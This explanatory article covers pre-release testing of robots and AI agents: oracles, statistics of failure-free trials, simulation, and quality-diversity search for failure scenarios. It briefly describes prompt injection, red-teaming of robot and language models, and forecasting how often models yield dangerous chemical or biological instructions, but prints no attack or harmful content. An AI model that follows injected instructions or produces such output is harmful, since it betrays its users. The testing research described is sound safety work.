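# Testing robots and AI agents before they interact with people

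## What has to be tested, and why it is hard

Testing an interactive robot or software agent before release means running it in trial situations to find out whether it does its task and what harm it may cause along the way. These systems include robot arms that share a workbench with a person, delivery robots, self-driving cars, and programs built on language models that book flights or change files for a user. In each case, the outcome depends on the person as well as the machine. No set of trials can include every place where such a system will work or everything people will do around it, so testers have to choose which situations to try. Much of the research concerns how to choose well and how much a good result proves.

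*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an imagined robot arm that helps people steam vegetables. When the vegetables are ready, the person empties the boiling water into a nearby sink and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. The developers run a user study with several participants, and the human and robot consistently do well together. The robot then goes to a home where the stove is far from the sink. One day the user is distracted and forgets to empty the pot. The robot picks up the full pot, stretches towards the stove, reaches its torque limit and drops the pot.

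The torque that a pot puts on a shoulder joint is its weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the joint. A full pot held close or an empty pot held far out may stay within the limit, but a full pot held far out exceeds it. The user study included neither the long reach nor the forgotten water, and a tester who varied only one of them might still have found no problem.

### The parts of a test

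The robot in this example is the *system under test*, and its behaviour stays fixed during the test. Its *policy* is the rule or trained model it uses to choose its next action. A *scenario* is one complete test situation, including the kitchen, the task and whatever the person does. *Scenario parameters* are the numbers that specify a scenario, such as the position of the stove and how prone the person is to mistakes. A *rollout* is one run, from the start of the task to its end or a time limit. Testers who work in simulation also need a *human model*, a program that stands in for the person and has its own policy.

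A rule, program or judge must then decide whether the run went well. Software engineers call this the *oracle*. In the running example from *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a restaurant robot starts in the kitchen with a map of the restaurant loaded and receives a command to drive to table 3. It passes if it avoids collisions, never exceeds 0.8 metres per second, stops within 0.3 metres of the table and reports that it has finished. A machine can easily check these criteria, but they do not settle whether a robot that cut in front of a waiter at 0.7 metres per second deserves to pass.

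Chur and colleagues adopt the standard definition of a *failure* as the inability of a system to perform its required functions within its specified performance limits. The underlying *fault* is the erroneous or missing code. With the pot, the fault could well be a missing check on the weight of the load.

A system's *operating conditions* are the places, tasks and people its developers intend to release it for. *Coverage* is the share of a stated set of situations or behaviours that the tests have reached, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what is in the set. For example, tests can cover every requirement on the developers' list and still not include a kitchen with a distant stove. Chur and colleagues add that even high coverage does not guarantee that the tests will find the defects.

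### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

A conventional software test supplies an input and compares the output with the right answer. A program that passes today will normally pass tomorrow. *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020) names four ways robots differ: their hardware is unreliable, their sensors and motors are noisy and sensitive to timing, they can meet a practically unlimited range of situations, and nobody can say exactly what correct behaviour is.

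A single pass is weak evidence because physical noise can make the same command produce a slightly different movement each time. According to Chur and colleagues, two copies of the same robot can also behave differently because of small deviations in their hardware. Simulators do not fully remove the problem, since some give different results on different computers. Testers therefore have to repeat each scenario, even though there are already too many to run once. If ten parameters describe a kitchen and its user, and each can take ten values, there are ten billion scenarios. Running each once, at one second per run, would take one computer more than 300 years. A real kitchen has far more than ten relevant properties, some of which nobody thinks of in advance. One engineer told Afzal and colleagues that some of his robot's hardware had begun to produce unexpected sensor data at −30°C, which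 the team had not anticipated before it happened in the field.

The missing specification is a separate problem, and more computing power does not solve it. Afzal and colleagues ask whether a robot that stops five centimetres from its exact destination has failed. The answer depends on what the robot is carrying and who is standing there. Automatic oracles usually check only the end state, such as whether the cup is on the shelf. *MANGO* (2026) compared these checks with automatically generated oracles that follow a task step by step, for robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The two agreed in 91% of 2,814 runs. Some disagreements came from mistakes in the generated oracles or defects in the simulator, but others were failures of procedure that the end-state check had missed. Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, object that pass/fail rules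 also leave out how well the robot did the job, and that human judges, who can assess this, are slow and subjective. They propose that a model that interprets video judge the runs and report its own uncertainty. This shifts part of the problem to the model, which somebody then has to test.

People are the hardest part to include in a test because they respond to the machine. Robotics developers commonly record sensor data in the field and play it back to a new version of the software. Afzal and colleagues point out that playback doesn't work when the robot and its surroundings influence each other. A recorded pedestrian keeps walking at the same pace whatever the robot does, whereas a real one might step back or wave the robot through. To simulate these reactions, testers need a model of human behaviour, and several of the papers reviewed by Chur and colleagues describe realistic modelling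 of pedestrians and other moving people as often infeasible.

People also change as they get used to a system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same study that experienced users interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, an increase that The Decoder describes as modest. Part of the shift may come from improvements in the product, or from differences between the users who stay and those who leave. Whatever the cause, first-time users in a trial will supervise the agent more closely than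 its users are likely to a year later. The same could happen with the kitchen robot if its owner stops watching it after many meals.

### Conversational and tool-using agents

The same scheme fits software agents. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the system under test is a language-model agent that serves customers. It can call a business's software tools and must follow the business's written rules. A second language model plays the customer. This *user simulator* corresponds to the human model in a robot test. The scenario consists of what the customer wants, what the database contains and what the rules allow, and the rollout is the conversation. At the end, the oracle compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for searches, bookings, changes and cancellations across several service domains.

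A check on the final database, like a check on where the cup ended up, misses what happened along the way. An agent that read one customer's address out to another and then booked the right flight would pass.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that repeated runs of one test can differ in the final answer, the tools the agent calls and its reasoning, because language models choose their words partly at random. To account for this, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, a measure that credits an agent with a task only if it succeeds in all of k attempts. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten, independently each time, will complete eight attempts in a row only 43% of the time. In 2024, agents built on models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Those models are long out of date, but the difference between succeeding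 once and succeeding every time still matters for any agent that will serve thousands of customers.

### What researchers and developers test

Chur and colleagues examined how far robotics research has adopted established software testing methods. They searched Scopus, a database of scholarly papers, for full-length papers with "robot" and "test" in the title or abstract and a robotics topic among the keywords, and got 21,068 hits. Screening by title left 705 papers, and screening by abstract left 249. They report 198 after further exclusions, although the exclusions they list would leave 192. A search by hand added 49, for a total of 247. When two reviewers independently screened a sample of 60 papers by title, they agreed on only half, and on a sample of 160 abstracts they agreed on 71%. Because the selection involved a good deal of judgement, another team might have chosen a noticeably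 different set, so the counts are better evidence of rough proportions than of exact numbers.

In that collection, 43 papers deal mainly with simulation as a test environment and 13 with testing in the real world. Another 41 concern field-based testing, in which developers run tests in the robot's actual working environment or derive them from data recorded there. Only six papers are about acceptance tests, which check whether the complete robot meets its users' requirements in a realistic setting, and four are about end-to-end tests, which check whether the complete robot works as its designers specified. Chur and colleagues still conclude that system-level testing dominates the literature, because they also count simulation and field work, which both tend to exercise the whole robot. That is a fair reading, but very few of the papers focus on acceptance testing, which is what the kitchen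 robot needed.

Only three papers cover unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, so failures often appear only when the whole robot is running and their causes are hard to trace. The reviewers found no robotics paper on boundary value analysis, a textbook method that tries values just inside and just outside a limit. For the kitchen robot, this would have meant testing loads slightly below and above what the arm can hold at full stretch. The reviewers also found that developers often pick difficult cases from experience, and they describe a lack of common standards and agreed coverage criteria. Without such criteria, it is hard to tell when a robot has been tested enough.

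Published research is an uncertain guide to how companies test robots. Afzal and colleagues took an early look at the practice itself by interviewing 12 practitioners from 11 companies and institutions, then excluded two who worked mainly on software unrelated to robots. The remaining sample is too small to show how common any practice is, and they don't claim that it does, but the interviews help explain the engineers' choices. Few of the engineers used simulation for testing, although all knew its theoretical advantages, and five doubted that simulators were faithful enough. They preferred to take the robot outside, in one case once or twice a week. One manager found it cheaper to pay an intern to test by hand than to build the camera system that automatic tests would require. Another engineer described a robot arm that moved unexpectedly and struck a tester's knee. One participant said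 that the customer would do "something really stupid with the robot" and that it was hard to imagine what.

That reluctance has since eased in places. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes how the robot maker ANYbotics piloted and then deployed simulation-based testing, and surveys eight of its engineers. In the pilot, one navigation system succeeded in 40.3% of 429 simulated tests, but the rate ranged from 75.0% among cylindrical obstacles to 23.1% in an L-shaped corridor. An average over layouts would be a poor guide to how the system would perform in a building full of corridors. Such evidence from inside companies remains scarce. Even for automated driving, where the stakes are high and the budgets large, *From Research to Practice* (2026) finds that accounts of industrial testing are rare.

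Developers of software agents seem to have roughly the opposite gap. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 user endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 87.3% had conventional software tests and 60.5% had tests related to security or safety. Only eight projects, or 5.1%, tested for prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file that divert the agent from its user's wishes) or other deliberate attacks. Tests of failures that build up over several tool calls were also rare. The study counts only tests in public repositories, so it may miss private testing, and the presence of a test does not show that it works. Still, developers of these projects test the small parts of their agents much more systematically than they test how the agents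 respond to text from strangers.

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a system is ready for release, and each answers a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | For the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical theory | How low a failure rate does a given number of runs support? | How many pots must the robot carry without a drop before its makers can claim fewer than one drop in 10,000? |
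| Simulation | In which situations does the system fail, if the simulator and the human model are right? | Which combinations of kitchen layout and human error end with a dropped pot? |
| Physical comparison | Does the real machine do what the simulated one did? | Does the real arm fail at the weight and reach that the simulator predicts? |
| Trials with people | How do people behave with the system in the situations on trial? | Do users empty the pot, and do they notice when they have forgotten? |
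| Field records | What happened after release, and how often? | How many pots fell in people's homes, and over how many meals? |

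## What a record without failures proves

To claim with the usual 95% confidence that the kitchen robot drops a pot in fewer than one in 10,000 meals, its makers need 29,956 meals in a row without a drop. One robot cooking three meals a day would take about 27 years to cook that many, and a hundred robots would take about 100 days.

The number comes from a short calculation. Suppose the robot drops a pot with probability p at every meal, and no meal affects another. The probability of n meals without a drop is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

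(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so the limit on p is roughly 3/n. That limit is about 10% after 30 clean runs and 1% after 300.

The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the robot is good enough. A good robot can also fail the test. One that drops a pot every 20,000 meals on average, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 meals without a drop. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to drop no more than about one pot per 134,000 meals.

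If the robot drops one pot during the trial, the tester has to find the drop rate at which *one drop or none* would have had a 5% chance. Supporting the same claim then takes about 47,400 meals, or about 63,000 with two drops and 77,500 with three. The makers should fix the length of the trial in advance. If they plan 29,956 meals, see one drop and then extend the trial to 47,400, the robot gets a second chance to pass, and one with a true rate of one drop in 10,000 meals will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

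One drop in 10,000 may also be too lax a target. In 100,000 homes with three meals a day, it would mean 30 dropped pots every day. To support a claim of less than one a month across all those homes, the makers would need about 27 million meals without a dropped pot. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that random tests may cover almost nothing but safe cases. Importance sampling addresses this by testing dangerous cases more often and correcting the estimate to account for it.

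### Cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

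That is the most favourable case. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, and the developers want an 80% chance that the test will show they are safer, they would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. If the cars are 5% safer, they would need 215 billion miles. Less serious events are easier to measure. For example, 1.6 million miles without a crash would match the human rate of reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish before release that the cars are safe with respect to deaths and injuries.

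A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* observes that asking whether a system will be safe enough before its release is different from asking whether a large fleet already in use has been safe enough. Accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to decide whether that type will be safe.

Aviation also has a much stricter target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours. This isn't excessive, since even at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long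 it would take to test against a similar target. If a computer is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is ten billion hours. On average, one copy on a test bench would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies would run for 114 years before the first failure.

Developers who repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement still face very long tests, because frequent faults turn up first and later repairs remove ever rarer ones. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which five successive repairs cut one program's chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in a command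 and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million inputs, and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A robot's safety monitor and its policy may also fail together if they use the same camera. To show that joint failures are rare enough, developers would again have to test for an infeasibly long time.

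Littlewood and Strigini calculate how likely a system is to keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. They assume that failures arrive at a constant rate and that the observer starts with no knowledge of that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million, so expecting it to last that long requires other evidence.

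Testing is still possible for more modest targets; a hundred robots could cook 29,956 meals, for example. The argument is decisive where failures must be so rare that the test would take longer than the product's lifetime.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Before testing a system, its makers have usually inspected the design, checked its safety mechanisms and run simulations. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test record, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. Few assessors can justify a prior in such detail, and the details have a large effect on the result when a test produces few failures or none.

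*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, whose authors include Strigini, the assessor states a design goal ε for the failure rate, the confidence θ that the system already meets it, and a floor below which no real system could go. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a clean record, this puts all the confidence θ exactly at the goal and all the doubt just above the limit p that the makers want to claim, where clean runs do least to expose a bad system. After n runs without failure, confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least:

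θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the kitchen robot is designed to drop something only once in a million meals, and its makers want 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000. If they were already 90% confident that the design met its goal, they need about 7,550 meals without a drop. At 50% they need about 29,700, nearly the same as under the 3/n rule, and at 10% about 51,900. The saving comes entirely from what they had good reason to believe before the first meal. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for road deaths, with 69 million miles needed when prior confidence is strong and 476 million when it is weak, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation.

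The 90% figure needs separate evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking similar systems that were verified in similar ways, finding the share that turned out after long use to be free of safety faults, and lowering that share to account for doubts about the data. They think the most promising candidates are simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. In the kitchen, that might be a separate circuit that stops the arm from lifting a load it cannot hold when fully extended.

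Littlewood and Strigini show how hard it is to justify high confidence from a developer's track record alone. If a development method has succeeded in all of m earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the expected chance of success in the next project is (m + 1) / (m + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. For the kitchen robot, each of those eight products would need about three million runs without a failure to show a failure rate of no more than one in a million. The products would also have to be similar to the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Developers who change a learned policy's structure and training data with each generation will struggle to find eight similar predecessors. The prior is much easier to defend when safety depends on a simple, separate mechanism than when it depends on the policy.

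With only these prior statements, the method also can't support a claim better than the design goal, however much testing is completed without a failure. A failure increases the amount of testing required, because it is much less likely in a system that meets the goal than in one that doesn't. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles.

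### What has to stay the same

All these calculations assume that each run is an independent sample of the conditions of actual use and that the machine stays the same between runs. People and software updates undermine these assumptions.

Test runs may not be independent. Suppose the 29,956 clean meals come from 300 homes, with about 100 meals in each. If drops depend mainly on the distance between stove and sink, a second meal in the same kitchen adds little evidence. The makers have in effect sampled 300 kitchens, so they cannot rule out that the robot regularly drops pots in up to 1% of homes. Users' behaviour also links runs, since someone who was nearly scalded on Monday will be careful on Tuesday. For a software agent, ten conversations that start from the same request are not independent tests. Extensions of the conservative method can account for such links. *Demonstrating Software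 Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that failures in a row call for more further testing than failures that are spread out.

The mix of situations can change even when the machine doesn't. Suppose the robot drops every full pot, but users in the trial are watching closely and forget to empty only one pot in 50,000. The robot then has a better than even chance of a clean record over 29,956 meals. A year later, the users have stopped watching and forget one pot in 500. The robot now drops 20 times as many pots as its makers claimed, with the same code. Such a drift seems realistic, given that experienced Claude Code users approved fewer of the agent's steps. Deliberate attacks make the calculation even less reliable, because attackers look for the rare input that causes a failure.

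After a system changes, its old record may no longer count. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper bound on the harm it might do. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much further driving an update requires. Suppose a car's old software has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. That last figure is higher than the 69 million for a new system with strong prior confidence, because the assessor of the new system starts out 90% confident that it meets its design goal, while the assessor of the update assumes only that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. Developers who update an agent every few weeks will rarely have time to rebuild the record.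 Staged release limits the risk while they try by restricting how many people use a new version at first.

A clean record also depends on somebody noticing failures. If the check for failures misses half of them, the limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 6/n. Butler and Finelli add that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Similarly, when a person stops a robot during a trial, nobody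 sees what it would have done next.

### Situations nobody has met

A tester may also want to know how often the system will meet something new. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this, which he credited to Alan Turing. The tester sorts the n observed runs into types, then divides the number of types that occurred exactly once by n. The result estimates the probability that the next run will be of a type not yet seen.

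Suppose the makers observe 2,000 meals and sort them by kitchen layout, kind of pot and user error. Forty combinations occur exactly once. The chance that the next meal brings a new combination is then about 40/2,000, or 2%. If the robot handled all 2,000 meals without a drop, the 3/n rule still limits its overall failure rate to 0.15%, because the combinations that were new when they turned up during the trial caused no drops either. But the makers can't claim to have checked every kind of situation, since about one meal in 50 will fall outside their list. The 2% estimate depends on how finely they sort the meals and, like the 3/n rule, assumes that the mix stays the same.

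Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, uses two imaginary roads in his slides to show why it matters how many kinds of rare surprise there are (Koopman, 2018). On either road, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. One road has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring every 100 million miles. The test reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the developers can fix them all. The other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring every 100 billion miles. The test reveals only about 1% of them, so after fixing those, the developers can still expect a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

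The Good-Turing estimate would distinguish the two roads. It estimates the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind as the share of past surprises whose kind has been seen only once. On the second road, that share would be about 990 out of roughly 1,000, or 99%. On the first, it would be close to zero.

Koopman's numbers are an illustration, and his slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", which means that many rare events together make up a large share of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) likewise claims only that such a distribution *could* make it impossible to reach safety by driving, failing and fixing. Conventional software offers some evidence of a similar pattern. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.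 Developers of kitchen robots or conversational agents would have to measure whether the same is true of the situations their systems face, and counting the types seen only once is an easy way to start.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

By the 3/n rule, a language model that gives no harmful answer to 1,000 test queries could still give about 300 in the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same queries by measuring how close each came to producing a bad answer. Answers vary from run to run, so a query that produces a refusal today may produce dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. They call a query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for a specific harmful sentence, calculate it directly from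 the model.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous queries, since these matter most. They convert each query's elicitation probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries too rare to appear in the test.

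Suppose, using invented numbers, that the elicitation probability q starts at one in a million for the top 1% of queries and at one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Between those two points, −ln q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln q falls by another third with each further factor of ten in rarity, to 6.1 for the top 0.01% and 4.1 for the top 0.001%. The worst query in 100,000 would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even though running each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have shown nothing.

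Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

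This is useful evidence that risk can grow predictably with scale, but the test conditions were favourable. A language model wrote all the queries, and the test and "deployment" sets came from the same source. The main experiments measured how likely the model was to produce particular words, as a stand-in for useful instructions. The simulated attackers also didn't change their approach after a refusal, although real ones would. For a robot arm or an agent that uses tools, the outcome depends on a sequence of actions and on people's responses, so testers can't read its probability directly from the model. They would have to run each situation many times with a simulated or real person.

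## How simulation is searched for many kinds of failure

In a simulator, the makers of the kitchen robot can try thousands of kitchens and users without spilling any water. They still have to decide which ones to try, and looking for the single worst scenario is of little use. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested an arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the person wants and helps to reach it. The worst user for that robot, who pushes the joystick steadily in the wrong direction, is easy to find in simulation but unlikely to exist. It is more useful to know how badly a person can steer before the robot fails, and how far apart two objects must be for the robot to tell which one the person wants. To find out, a tester needs the worst run for each combination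 of steering error and distance between the objects.

*Quality diversity* optimisation searches for a collection of good solutions that differ in chosen respects. In failure search, a "good" solution is a scenario in which the system does badly. Nikolaidis uses this idea as the basis of a general framework for testing robots and agents, and other researchers have used it to test self-driving cars and to find prompts that make language models misbehave.

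### What the search maximises

The scenario parameters form a list of numbers, θ (theta). Running the scenario produces two kinds of result. The *objective*, f(θ), is a score that the search is designed to raise, usually how badly the task went. The *measures*, m(θ), are properties that the tester wants to vary across runs. The search looks for bad runs across the whole range of each measure, without favoring high or low values.

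In the pot example, Nikolaidis's two measures are how rationally the user behaved and how far the pot was from the stove. The accident has a low value for rationality, a high value for distance and a high objective value.

Since the measures can take infinitely many values, the tester divides each range into intervals. The resulting grid is the *archive*, and each of its M cells can hold one scenario. The goal is to maximise the sum of the objectives over all cells:

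J = f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M)

Here θ₁ is the scenario stored in cell 1, and so on. An empty cell counts as zero, so testers define f to be nonnegative. The sum rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a worse run for an occupied one, so a second spill of the same severity in the same cell adds nothing.

In the joystick test, θ consisted of nine numbers, four for the coordinates of two bottles on a table and five for sideways shifts of up to 5 cm in the simulated user's steering path. The objective was the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, with a limit of ten seconds. The two measures were the distance between the bottles, divided into 25 intervals, and the total deviation of the user's path from a straight line, divided into 100, which gave an archive of 2,500 cells.

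### Why random sampling covers so little

Drawing every parameter at random is the simplest way to fill an archive, but it doesn't produce an even spread of measures. Suppose a tester scatters ten objects at random over a counter one metre square and uses the average distance between them as a measure of clutter. That average will be about 52 cm, and most scenes will fall within about 10 cm of it. The chance that all ten objects land in the same quarter of the counter is one in 262,144. Thousands of random scenes will therefore fall into a few cells in the middle of the range, and the archive will be missing the very cluttered kitchens.

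Fontaine and Nikolaidis measured the effect in their joystick test. 10,000 random scenarios filled 48.4% of the cells for bottle distance and path deviation. When they replaced path deviation with an estimate of how rational the user appeared, random sampling filled only 22.3%. One stray movement was enough to make a user look irrational, and most random users made at least one. With the same number of simulations, a quality diversity search called MAP-Elites filled about 63% of the cells in both cases.

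### The search loop

The framework repeats four steps. It *samples* scenario parameters, *generates* the scene in a simulator, *evaluates* it by running the robot and the simulated person, and *updates* the archive. It stops when it has used up its simulation budget or the archive is full enough for the tester's purposes.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, carries out the loop in a very simple way. After a first batch of random scenarios, it picks a stored scenario at random and makes a small random change to each parameter:

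θ′ = θ + σN(0, I)

N(0, I) stands for independent draws from a bell curve, and σ (sigma) sets how large the changes are. The program simulates the new scenario θ′ and uses the scenario's measures to find its cell. The program stores θ′ there if the cell is empty or holds a scenario with a lower objective, and otherwise discards it.

In a toy archive for the pot, each scenario has three parameters: how far the arm must reach, how much water the user leaves in the pot, and the weight of the empty pot. The first two are also the measures, and each is divided into three intervals: 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100 cm for reach, and 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 litres for water. The arm can hold 3 kg at one metre, not counting its own weight. The objective is the weight of the pot and water multiplied by the reach, as a percentage of that limit, so 3 kg at 70 cm scores 70. Any scenario in which the arm drops the pot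 scores 100.

The archive starts with three of its nine cells filled:

- 50 cm, 0.5 litres and a 1 kg pot, which scores 25
- 70 cm, 1.5 litres and a 1.5 kg pot, which scores 70
- 90 cm, 0.5 litres and a 2 kg pot, which scores 75

The sum J is 170. Three rounds might go as follows.

| Stored scenario picked | New scenario after random changes | Score | What happens | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cm, 1.5 l, 1.5 kg | 90 cm, 1.6 l, 1.4 kg | 90 | Cell for a long reach and 1–2 litres is empty, so the scenario goes in | 260 |
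| 90 cm, 1.6 l, 1.4 kg | 90 cm, 2.2 l, 1.4 kg | 100 (pot dropped) | Cell for a long reach and 2–3 litres is empty, so the scenario goes in | 360 |
| 90 cm, 0.5 l, 2 kg | 90 cm, 0.2 l, 1.8 kg | 60 | Cell already holds a scenario that scores 75, so the program discards the new one | 360 |

The second round finds the dropped pot by changing a scenario that the first round had stored even though nothing went wrong in it. A search that kept only failures would have discarded that scenario. Researchers call such scenarios *stepping stones*.

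Because the outcome can vary from run to run, the program averages several runs of each scenario. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, a method for testing vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that act on camera images and an instruction. Q-DEG uses four runs per scene, which gives only a rough estimate. A scene in which the robot fails a quarter of the time will produce three or more failures in four runs about 5% of the time. Each cell keeps its highest score, so after hundreds of attempts the stored failure rate is likely to be too high. A tester should run the stored scenarios again before quoting their scores.

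### Steering the search towards improvement

MAP-Elites changes parameters without favouring any direction, whereas CMA-ME (*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites*) learns which changes work well. It uses an established optimiser, CMA-ES, which draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over all the parameters, ranks them, and shifts the distribution towards the best. A table of numbers called the covariance matrix records how widely to vary each parameter and which parameters to vary together.

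CMA-ES on its own ranks candidates by their objective and heads for the single worst failure. CMA-ME ranks them by how much they improve the archive:

Δ = f(θ′) − f(scenario already in that cell)

For an empty cell, the improvement is f(θ′), and CMA-ME ranks candidates that fill new cells above all others. If the three new scenarios in the toy example had come from one batch, their improvements would have been 90, 100 and −15. The next batch would contain more scenarios with a long reach and a lot of water.

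CMA-ME can leave a productive region too soon to find failures that take many small steps to reach. After it stores a scenario with a score of 90, finding one that scores 100 in the same cell counts as an improvement of only 10, so the search moves to cells where it can gain more.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, address this with CMA-MAE, which gives each cell a threshold t that rises gradually. It computes the improvement as f(θ′) − t. Whenever a new scenario beats the threshold, the threshold moves part of the way towards the new score:

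t becomes (1 − α)t + αf(θ′)

The learning rate α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the search finds five scenarios in a row that each score 100 and belong to the same cell, which starts empty with a threshold of 0. With α = 0.5, the improvements are:

| Find | Improvement under CMA-ME | Threshold before | Improvement under CMA-MAE | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
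| 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 93.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 96.875 |

CMA-ME has no reason to stay after the first find. CMA-MAE loses interest slowly and has time to look for something worse nearby.

The threshold also helps when many failures have the same score, which is common in robot tests. In the joystick test, every run that hit the time limit scored ten seconds. Once CMA-ME has filled the cells around it with timeouts, each new timeout there brings an improvement of zero, so the ranking can't guide the search. Under CMA-MAE, the improvement depends on how often the search has visited a cell. If α = 0.1 and every failure scores 100, a new failure brings an improvement of 81 in a cell with two earlier failures and 35 in a cell with ten. The search therefore moves gradually towards the cells it has visited least.

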